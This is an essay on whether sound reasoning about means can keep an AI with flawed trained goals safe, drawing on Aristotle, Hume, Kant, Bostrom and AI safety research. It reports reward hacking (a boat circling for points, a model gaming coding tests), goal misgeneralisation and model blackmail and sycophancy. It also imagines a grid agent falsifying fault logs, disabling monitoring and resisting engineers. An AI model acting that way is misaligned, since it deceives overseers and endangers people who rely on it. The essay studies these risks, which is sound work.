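# Can good reasoning about means keep an AI safe when its trained goals are flawed?

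## What the question asks

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it concerns agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code or operating equipment, to achieve a goal. An agent can fail because it pursues its goals badly or because its goals are wrong. In the second case, its skill seems to add to the danger. The question is whether an agent with flawed goals could still be safe because it reasons well about how to pursue them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about the answer, partly because they interpret the question differently.

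### Means and ends

Instrumental reasoning is working out which actions will achieve a goal one already has. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It makes sense for them to stop buying cigarettes and see less of other smokers, and it would be irrational to take no steps towards quitting. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill, which covers prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.

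An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file, but most people do because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

Nothing in this definition passes judgement on the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates two questions that the word "rational" tends to run together: whether a person's attitudes and actions fit with one another, and what the person ought to do. Take a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. In intending to press it he is perfectly coherent. If what one ought to do depends on what is really of value, he ought not to press it, and his coherence is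 beside the point. "Good reasoning about means" has the thin sense here: coherence, plus accurate forecasts of what one's actions will do. (Let it include an eye for which ends are worth having, and the definition settles the whole question in advance.)

### What developers score and what training leaves behind

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their goals directly. They choose a numerical measure of performance, called the training objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system over many trials to improve its score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward the system receives for its actions in an environment. The goals and dispositions the system has after training are called its trained objective, which may not match the training objective.

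*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which training selected a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose a shape that does so, but the cap has no goal. Some trained systems may likewise have no goal. Others may search through possible plans for ones that rate well against an objective of their own. Once training stops, such a system's choices depend on that objective and no longer on the score developers used to train it.

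The same paper introduced two terms now common in the field. Outer alignment is success at goal specification, which means stating a training objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the goals the system acquires. Hubinger and colleagues used the second term only for systems that run an internal search of the kind just described. A wider sense, which covers any goal that shows in a system's behaviour, is more useful for present-day models, because nobody can say with confidence what goes on inside them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, the leading systems have. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by inferring goals from behaviour. If a system's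 behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well, they count that task as the system's goal in that setting, whether or not the system represents it internally or desires it.

### A wrong score, and a right score wrongly learned

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that points would reflect finishing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players, so circling was the better policy under that score. DeepMind (2020)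 later used the case to explain how rewards for intermediate steps, which developers add to make a task easier to learn, can change which behaviour is best.

The companion case is a maze with keys and locked chests, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) adapted from an existing game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. It did still open some chests, though retellings tend to say it ignored them altogether. There was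 nothing wrong with the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains, for a version of the same maze, that keys have only instrumental value under the intended goal, but the agent behaved as though collecting them had become a final goal.

Researchers call the boat's behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective in a way its designers did not want. The key collector shows goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only looked like the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by score, since the boat got a high score and an agent that misgeneralises gets a low one. A developer who watches only the score will therefore miss the boat's fault, and will notice the key collector's fault only if someone still measures the score after training.

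Competence can make a flawed goal more harmful. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, skilfully avoiding every obstacle while accumulating negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

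These are small agents in toy worlds, and David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the larger fears about AI, stresses this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he argues that misgeneralisation should narrow as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. That is true, but a model that can explain the mistake may still make it, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a little evidence of this. When the researchers put a useless key into a simple grid world, a language-model agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Given two paths, it favoured the one with the key and collected it about two-thirds of the time. The researchers conjecture that training had linked keys with progress in games,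 and that this association affected the agent's behaviour despite the goal in its instructions. The same agent reliably solved tasks where the key did open a door, so this is a quirk and nowhere near a catastrophe, but it is recognisably the same quirk the small agents had, in a much more knowledgeable kind of system.

### A coding agent on a power grid

Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity grid puts an AI coding agent in charge of its software. The agent writes and installs updates to the programs that balance supply, open and close breakers, and log faults. During training, its developers scored it on the number of outages in the log and on whether its code passed a set of automated tests.

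The scenario is invented, but its parts are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists energy grids among the critical environments in which a loss of control over an AI system would matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a documented case of an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

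This agent could have either kind of flaw. Its score counts outages in the log, so it could improve the score by raising the threshold at which the logging program records a fault. Homes would still lose power while the score improved, as with the boat. Even if the developers had counted outages perfectly, the agent might have learned to pursue passing tests for its own sake, because every passing test during training went along with a healthier grid. If engineers then wanted to suspend the tests during a storm and run the grid by hand, the agent would keep restarting the test suite. Passing tests would play the role of the keys, and a steady supply of electricity, which the agent had stopped caring about, would play the role of the chest.

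An engineer who sees only an agent's behaviour may find it hard to tell whether a harmful act reflects a bad final goal or only a bad means to some other goal. If the agent switches off a monitoring program, it may be trying to lower the outage count, or it may have a standing aim of escaping oversight. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes this distinction for real models: blackmail or sabotage can be malign even when a model uses it only as a means, but it remains unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control an enduring goal. The distinction matters here because better reasoning might lead an agent to reject a bad means, but it is less obvious how it would lead the agent to reject a bad final goal.

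### Four things "suffices" could mean

Suppose the grid agent has ended up with the goal of keeping the number in the log low. The most ambitious hope is that reasoning will correct this goal. The agent would consider what the number is for, recognise that an unrecorded outage still leaves a hospital running on its generator, and adopt a better goal. Thorstad offers some encouragement. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. It is hard to tell whether reasoning repaired a bad goal, or whether training had already given the model decent values and the aim in the prompt was only an instruction that those values could override. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or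 less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, will suspect the second explanation.

Prudence is a weaker requirement. A prudent agent keeps its bad goal but concludes that tampering with the log would serve it poorly, because the engineers would find out and replace the agent, which could then no longer affect the number. Its reasoning restrains how it pursues the goal without improving the goal. The essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* describes a version of this for agents that must deal with one another, in which the best way to appear transparent and well disposed is often to be so. Such restraint lasts only as long as the agent concludes that it serves its goal. Similar reasoning might lead the agent to make itself hard to replace. That is the worry behind instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final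 goals have reason to seek the same means, such as power and survival.

Another approach is for the agent to treat the score as uncertain evidence of what the engineers really want. It notices that a higher threshold would cut the count, concludes that the engineers almost certainly didn't intend this, and asks them. "Assistance games" are a formal version of this approach, in which a system must infer a person's goals and act on them while still unsure what they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* presents them as a way for systems to learn goals that people have only partly stated, and notes that it is still unclear what someone's true goals are when their preferences are incomplete or shift under influence.

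The question can also be about values that limit which means an agent will use. The grid agent wants its low number but will not lie or falsify records to get it. People often have such values. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. On this reading, values about means prevent harm that the agent's goals fail to prevent.

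Doubt about the goal and scruples about the means may each depend on a sound value the agent already holds, which complicates both cases. The doubting agent asks the engineers what they meant because it cares what they meant. If it ultimately wanted the low number, it would treat their intentions as one more fact about its surroundings, useful for predicting when they might interfere. The scrupulous agent values honesty, or something close to it. An example in *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally. Anton could get a free laptop by lying about the age of his old one, but he holds back partly because lying now would make him more of a liar later. That gives him a reason to hold back only if he already minds becoming a liar.

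A fair way to test an argument that good reasoning keeps an AI safe is to remove the good value it relies on and see whether the reasoning still leads to the safe act. If it doesn't, the argument supports putting a good value in a particular place, which could be well worth doing and may be easier than getting every goal right. But it doesn't show that good reasoning is enough.

### Safe, good, and safe for how long

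Safe, in this question, means doing no serious harm. Good means having the right values, which is a good deal more. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws a similar line between minimalist alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and maximalist alignment, which aims at the correct or best values. A system could be safe and reliable, he remarks, and still a long way from what is best. A grid agent that cares only about its number, yet never falsifies the log or leaves anyone in the dark, would be safe without being good. The lower bar helps the "yes" side, which does not have to show that reasoning makes an agent good. (Even Gabriel's minimalist version includes *some* scheme of human values, so it does not show that safety can do without them.)

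Whether an agent is safe also depends on when it is judged, since it may be safe so far only because it can't yet do much damage. Shah and colleagues saw this on a small scale with an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, in a world where trees grew back more slowly the fewer there were. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and its behaviour fitted "chop sustainably" just as well as "chop as fast as possible". Once it got good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest and went through a long stretch of almost no reward before it learned restraint. In a variant where a cleared forest never grew back, the agent had no trees left to learn from.

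Current AI systems leave the same ambiguity at a larger scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts current capabilities below the level needed for a loss of human control, so the absence of one so far is weak evidence about the systems' goals or prudence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing work on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable, and early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their feedback rewards by mistake. A grid agent that cannot edit the fault log without crashing it will have a spotless record. To call a more capable version safe, we would need a reason to expect it to leave the log alone once it can change the entries unnoticed.

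## What philosophers have said about cleverness without good character

Philosophers have long asked whether skill at getting what one wants improves the wants themselves. Aristotle gave the most detailed early answer in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argues that a person can be excellent at reaching goals and still lack the kind of wisdom that makes someone act well. Many later philosophers agreed with him but disagreed with each other about whether reason can influence which goals a person has.

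### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle ends Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics with a puzzle about why we need practical wisdom, by which he means knowing what is good for a human being to do and being able to act on it. If being just is a matter of character, knowing about justice seems to add nothing, much as studying medicine makes nobody healthier. And people who aren't yet good could just obey someone wise, as patients obey a doctor without learning medicine.

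Aristotle holds that virtue makes a person aim at the right target, and practical wisdom makes them take the right means to it. He defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever target one has set oneself. This ability is praiseworthy when the target is noble, but when the target is bad it is "mere smartness", in W. D. Ross's translation. Practical wisdom requires cleverness and also a correct view of what is best, because practical reasoning starts from a premise about the end to be pursued. Any end could appear in that premise, but Aristotle thinks only a good person sees which one belongs there, since wicked people are mistaken about the starting points of action. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

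An earlier chapter of Book VI describes a bad man who is clever. He is good at reasoning about means in the thin sense, and he gets exactly what he set out to get by calculation. In one sense he has deliberated correctly, but he has got himself a great evil.

Aristotle also thinks good character depends on good reasoning. Children and animals can be naturally brave or gentle, but he thinks these qualities do harm without reason to guide them, like a strong body that stumbles because it cannot see. He would therefore also worry about an agent with excellent goals and poor judgement.

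Aristotle's argument depends mostly on the claim that vice distorts the starting point, but he asserts this claim more than he defends it. Many criminals seem to know that theft is wrong. If they do, their problem is that they don't care, and the argument needs a different explanation of why their cleverness falls short of wisdom.

Aristotle's reply to the suggestion about obedience also depends on how much one asks of people. He says that someone who does what the law requires unwillingly, in ignorance, or for an ulterior motive is not yet just. But safety requires less than justice, and obeying someone wise might be enough for it. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a close reading of the chapter, gives an example of why obedience is harder than it sounds. A woman decides to offer money to her brother, who is out of work and proud. Her decision leaves open whether to raise it at home or over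 lunch, how bluntly to put it, and what to do when he first refuses. Someone given only the instruction "offer him help" could easily do it badly. (On the paper's reading, Aristotle's full reply also depends on the idea that acting well is like speaking a language, which a person who merely copies the sounds isn't doing.) Instructions to a grid agent would have similar gaps, and an agent whose only goal is the number in the log will fill them in whatever way serves that goal.

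### Four guests and a dish of cakes

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses appetite, or desire that doesn't come from reasoning about what is good. He distinguishes four conditions a person can be in, and his example of something sweet can be extended to illustrate all four. Four dinner guests have each eaten enough when the host brings out honey cakes.

The temperate guest, who has the virtue, doesn't want food she shouldn't eat. The self-controlled guest wants it badly, judges that she shouldn't eat it, and leaves it alone. The weak-willed guest makes the same judgement and eats it anyway. The self-indulgent guest, who has the vice, eats it because he thinks one should always take the pleasure at hand. He may not be hungry. Aristotle thinks worse of a man who overindulges with little appetite than of one who does so with a strong appetite, because the first man might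 behave even worse if his appetite were strong.

The weak-willed guest is puzzling because he seems to know better. Socrates denied that such people exist and attributed their conduct to ignorance. Aristotle thinks this contradicts the plain facts, though his own explanation concedes much to Socrates. The guest holds a general rule against eating more sweets, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this cake is sweet. When appetite is present, he acts on those beliefs instead of the rule, though he can still recite it. Aristotle compares him to a drunk reciting the verses of Empedocles, a beginner who strings together the phrases of a science without yet understanding it, and an actor on stage.

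Aristotle says that a clever man can be weak-willed, and *Reason in Action in Aristotle* suggests one way this could happen: the man fails to carry out what he decided, but skilfully carries out what he is inclined to do instead. For example, a man who has decided not to eat more cake might work out where his host keeps the spare ones. Aristotle likens a weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and a wicked person to a city that uses its wicked laws. A grid agent with a bad final goal is like the wicked city, where more efficient administration makes matters worse.

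Aristotle concludes that the weak-willed man is easier to cure than the self-indulgent man, because he never believed he should pursue these pleasures and so is easily persuaded to change his mind. He first considers the opposite view, that the self-indulgent man is easier to cure because he acts on conviction and someone might talk him out of it, while the weak-willed man has already heard the argument and agreed with it. The same chapter adds that reasoning doesn't teach the starting points of either mathematics or conduct. In conduct, virtue teaches them, whether it is natural or produced by habit. This counts against the hope that an AI system could argue itself out of a flawed goal.

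Self-control looks more promising. Aristotle says that neither the temperate nor the self-controlled person does anything contrary to reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, although only the self-controlled person has bad desires to resist. The two therefore behave alike in this respect. He still denies that self-control is enough for practical wisdom, and *Why does Aristotle Think that Ethical Virtue is Required for Practical Wisdom?* (2012) offers a reason. The self-controlled person fails to take a specifically rational pleasure in acting finely, so her reason is at fault as well as her appetites. That may be right about wisdom, but someone concerned only with how a person behaves would have little reason to object to self-control.

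But the self-controlled guest resists the cakes only because she has a sound judgement about what she ought to do.

Standing firm on a bad judgement doesn't help either. Aristotle's example comes from a play by Sophocles, in which Odysseus talks the young Neoptolemus into a plan that involves lying to a sick man. Neoptolemus can't go through with it because telling the lie pains him, so a decent feeling stops him from acting on bad reasoning. Aristotle says he deserves praise for not sticking to what Odysseus had persuaded him to do.

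### Whether habit alone sets the ends

If argument doesn't teach people their ends, upbringing presumably does, though scholars disagree about how large a part it plays. Jessica Moss's *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) takes its title from Aristotle's words and reads them literally. Hämäläinen sets out Moss's case in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value* in order to oppose it. On Moss's reading, people come to enjoy acting well by doing it repeatedly, and they remember that enjoyment. When they later imagine a good action, it strikes them as pleasant, and finding it pleasant in this way is seeing it as good. This happens through imagination, which Moss counts as a non-rational capacity that people share with animals. People then use reason to put the goal into words and plan how to reach it. Even a soldier who fights to the death does so because habit has made the thought of it attractive.

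Moss can point to Aristotle's remark that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. Hämäläinen replies that reason might grasp an end without deliberating about it, somewhat as one sees that a figure is a triangle. He also points out that Aristotle doesn't call anyone good in the strict sense unless they have practical wisdom. The good person's pleasures may be reliable signs of what is good without being how the person discovers it. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* takes a middle position, on which character and reason jointly specify a good person's aims. In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani (2024) argues that habit and reflection need not compete, because forming habits is part of how virtuous people come to see the world rightly.

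According to Hämäläinen, Moss has since given reason a larger role. On her revised view, a person's character determines what kind of thing they want, and they use reason to work out which things are of that kind. She compares this to someone who wants a certain sort of thing but isn't sure what qualifies, and so defers to a wise parent or friend. Such a person must already want the right sort of thing, and so must an AI system that asks its engineers what they meant.

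This dispute matters less for someone whose ends are already bad, because neither side thinks that getting better at finding means would be enough to correct them. If Moss is right, reasoning never supplied the ends and can't be relied on to replace them. Her critics think reason does help to set ends, but the reason they have in mind is that of a well-brought-up person, which Aristotle distinguishes from cleverness.

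### Robbers, scratched fingers and scoundrels

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the 1270s, developed Aristotle's view by distinguishing three kinds of prudence, two of which wicked people can have. In question 47 of the second part of the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that a robber who devises suitable ways to rob people has "false prudence", which resembles real prudence only in its skill. A merchant or a sailor can have genuine but incomplete prudence, directed at trade or sailing and not at the good of a whole life. A person who judges rightly about life as a whole but fails to act on that judgement also has incomplete prudence. Complete prudence deliberates, judges and acts well for the sake of a good life, and Aquinas says no sinner has it. Most AI systems are like the merchant in that they are built to be good at a particular job, and we can't tell from their skill at the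 job what else they will do to get it done.

In Question 55, Aquinas also condemns craftiness, the use of false or deceptive means, even when the end is good. He is therefore judging means by a standard that doesn't depend on the end. Anyone who hopes that honesty could restrain an agent with bad goals needs such a standard.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denies that reason sets ends. He calls reason "the slave of the passions". Reason discovers facts, including what causes what, and the passions supply everything a person aims at. A passion doesn't describe the world, so it can't be false or conflict with reason. For example, Hume says it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

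Hume does allow for two kinds of correction. People can want something because of a false belief about it, or choose means that won't achieve their end, and Hume thinks that once they see the mistake they give up the desire without a struggle. If the key-collecting agent in the maze wanted keys only because it expected them to open chests, it would stop wanting them once it found that it had more keys than chests. If it wants keys for their own sake, it has made no mistake that it could discover.

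The most relevant difference between Hume and Aristotle here is that Aristotle's wicked man is wrong about what is best, while Hume's man with the scratched finger isn't wrong about anything. Someone who is wrong might in principle find out, even if Aristotle doubts that argument will show him his mistake. An AI system with a flawed goal could easily be like Hume's man.

Like Hume, Immanuel Kant thinks skill at finding means can serve bad ends as well as good ones. The *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens with the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage, perseverance, self-control and calm reflection can do great harm if the will that uses them is bad. Kant says a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and also more abominable in our eyes. He also says that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing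 him are of equal worth in so far as each achieves its purpose. Unlike Hume, Kant holds that reason can tell people what to aim at, whatever they happen to desire, and that its proper task is to produce a good will. Whether an argument about what to aim at could motivate an AI system depends on much more than the system's skill at planning.

Prudence is mostly coolness and self-control, so the scoundrel who has both counts against the hope that prudence will keep a bad agent safe, though he doesn't refute it. A hot-headed thief robs the shop while a policeman is standing outside, whereas a cool one waits and may even conclude that honest work pays better. Coolness prevents crimes of impulse but makes possible the ones that take planning. Whether it makes a scoundrel safer on balance therefore depends on what he would gain from a well-planned crime and how likely he is to be caught. As an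 AI system became more capable, it would have more to gain and be less likely to be caught.

### What a trained model has instead

None of Aristotle's four conditions fits the boat that circled for points or the agent that hoarded keys. He says that animals can't be weak-willed, because they have only imagination and memory of particular things, and so no general judgements to act against. The key collector had no judgement against collecting keys, so its habit wasn't weakness of will either.

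Language models are harder to classify because they can state the judgement. The grid-world agent that picked up a useless key, despite the goal in its instructions, looks a little like the weak-willed guest. But the guest's rule against more cakes is his own, and it isn't clear that an instruction in a prompt is a model's own judgement in the same way. It may be just one of several influences on the output. Fluent talk about ethics is also weak evidence of what will guide the speaker's conduct, as with Aristotle's drunk who recites Empedocles.

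*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) takes up the comparison directly, and the nearest thing it describes to appetite is a set of internal patterns that represent emotion concepts. Researchers found such patterns in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and altering them changed the model's rates of reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). These patterns can therefore influence conduct while the task stays the same, roughly as appetite does in a person. Zare calls this functional emotion and draws no conclusion about whether the model feels anything. Zare also allows for a more deflationary reading, on which a model trained on human writing has learned how fear relates to anger or shame and uses this to predict text.

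A text-only model has nothing as insistent as appetite. It can ignore a sentence saying that a battery is low, and a later prompt can contradict that sentence, but a flat battery stops the machine whatever the text says. Zare thinks emotion in the full sense needs conditions like the flat battery, which affect the system's own ability to continue. As a first test, researchers could give an agent a computing budget that really runs out and see whether the shrinking budget reorganises its planning in a way that a description of one doesn't.

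Training is the AI counterpart of habituation. Zare argues that training, like upbringing, changes internal workings and dispositions, not only outward behaviour. The important questions are what the feedback rewards and how the resulting habits carry over to new situations. Feedback based on evaluators' approval can instil good habits, but it can also reward flattery or behaving well only when a test seems to be under way. Human upbringing has the same weakness, since children begin by working for praise. Aristotle hopes that they come to enjoy good conduct for itself, and it is hard to say what would show that a model had done the same.

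Zare finds current models most lacking in character. To have it, a system would need a stake in its own continuation, a history that changes how it evaluates things (a stored transcript isn't enough), and a lasting model of itself that ties this history to its values. In one study Zare cites, the values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. In another, researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that they could use to steer its character traits. Both suggest that a model's persona is more like an adjustable setting than a commitment. The three conditions come from philosophical argument and theories of human emotion, and Zare acknowledges that nobody has shown that character requires them.

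Zare also expresses practical wisdom in symbols. Let *x* be the agent's internal state at a given step, *c* the real situation, and *ĉ* the agent's estimate of that situation. The agent's next state depends on *x* and *c*, while its action depends on *x* and *ĉ*. Practical wisdom includes the skill of estimating *c* accurately, which means noticing what matters in the circumstances. Two grid agents could follow the same policy and still act differently in a storm, because one reads the suspended tests as a fault and the other as an emergency measure. Zare adds a region *V(c)*, the set of internal states appropriate in situation *c*, and calls a disposition virtuous if it reliably brings the agent into that region, even after a disturbance. The notation doesn't specify which states belong in *V(c)*. People have to decide that on moral grounds, so the formal version doesn't answer Aristotle's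 question about ends.

The same gap also allows for what Zare calls artificial vice. An architecture that could support stable good dispositions could equally support stable dispositions towards domination, deception or excessive self-preservation. Zare proposes testing for stability by temporarily disturbing a model's internal state and seeing whether it recovers, alongside a second model that behaves identically in evaluations but reached that behaviour by a different route. Recovery would show that a disposition is deep-seated but not that it is good, because a vicious one might recover just as well.

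Giving a system character therefore carries a risk. One of Zare's conditions is that the system have a stake in its own survival, and Zare accepts that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. But leaving character out isn't obviously safer. A model with no settled dispositions has no settled vices, but it may also have nothing that reliably keeps it behaving well when a prompt or a long conversation pushes it to behave badly. An agent in charge of a power grid would only have to behave badly once to cause serious harm.

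## Whether better reasoning would correct bad goals

Hume thought that reasoning could not show a man he was wrong to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about every possible mind. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

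If he is right, making an AI system more intelligent doesn't guarantee that its goals will improve. His critics reply that the intelligence people worry about is more than skill at planning, and that it may also bring an ability to see when a goal isn't worth pursuing.

### How much follows from the definition

Much of the thesis follows from Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at instrumental reasoning. A planner in this sense starts with a goal and searches for actions that would achieve it. If its goal changes, it searches just as well for different actions. Bostrom's examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong preference for being stupid might not stay intelligent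 for long.

This definition keeps the thesis clear of an old dispute about rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. (He would presumably book all his surgery for Tuesdays.)

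Bostrom treats moral knowledge the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a system could plan very well and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them.

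The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the switch from this claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The criticism is fair for any forecast that rests on the thesis alone. But the claim about possibility is enough to show that skill at planning doesn't guarantee a good goal. It leaves open whether something that usually accompanies the skill would improve the goal.

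### A mind that can step back

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as a claim about planning skill but deny that it supports the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The usual argument for that fear combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in nearly every field, is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon say this argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. In the claim about control, it means a greater degree of the general intelligence that people have, while in the orthogonality thesis it means planning skill.

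Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI risk fails whichever single meaning of "intelligence" it uses throughout. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, so a system with more of it should be able to do the same. If the system has only planning skill, it is unclear how it becomes dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to notice that winning depends on things outside the game, such as electricity or its opponent's state of mind. Müller and Cannon think a system that could do this could also consider whether winning matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

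Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that its chances would improve if everyone were dead. They also suppose it could never think that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the system could have the first two thoughts but not the last two.

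There is some reason to separate the thoughts about the off switch and the dead opponents from the moral thoughts. A planner is trying to work out how to win, and the first two bear on that, while whether winning is worthwhile does not. The system would probably have the moral thoughts anyway, since it has to predict people who have them. For example, it would know that its opponent considers bribery dishonourable, and would use that knowledge to offer the bribe discreetly.

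Dung's reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* is similar. He argues that knowing what is right is an ability, and that the thesis separates goals from all abilities, including moral ones. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It might also be able to revise its goal but have no motive to, because it currently wants paperclips and a revision would probably mean fewer of them.

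Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply, asking whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation and whether a superintelligent AI without motivation would be dangerous. The second worry does not apply to Dung's paperclip maker, which has plenty of motivation but no moral motivation.

Müller and Cannon's better evidence is that people do change their goals. They say that even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could think it over and stop caring about them. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers, who refuse food, make that doubtful. He also suggests that people and AI systems may simply differ, which is possible but doesn't explain much. A more useful explanation, which Müller and Cannon mention themselves, is that people often reflect on a goal because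 it conflicts with another one. An arms dealer who gives up the trade for his children's sake already cared about his children. An agent with a single final goal would have no such conflict to make it reflect.

An agent with several final goals, some of them decent, might well reason its way out of a bad one. This is the most hopeful idea in Müller and Cannon's paper, because nobody has shown that a system trained on the whole range of human writing would end up with just one goal. But the decent goals must already be present and strong enough to outweigh the bad one.

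### Beliefs that move the believer

Some philosophers deny that an agent could know what is right and not care. According to their view, moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung discusses an argument by Olle Häggström that combines internalism with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If those truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, this knowledge would motivate it to act on them.

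Both premises have considerable support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, while 45 per cent favoured the opposing view. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers accept both premises than one might expect from the separate figures.

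Dung then grants internalism in its strong form and argues that it still doesn't help. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. An internalist can accept that such people exist but would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses moral words without fully meaning them. Similarly, a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would conclude that the announcement wasn't sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting".

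Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but that other desires can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be normal or rational in the required sense, or its other desires might be stronger than its moral motivation.

Dung's reply seems right. It also shows that internalism is of little use to an engineer, because it is a theory about when to call something a moral judgement. An engineer who accepts internalism still has to find out whether the grid agent will tamper with the fault log.

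### Learning values along with facts

Another objection comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes. Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, a system that became good at solving problems in general would tend to become morally responsive in the process, and that responsiveness would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Railton pointed to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. His claim is about what tends to happen, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, but if true, it would make the thesis much less alarming.

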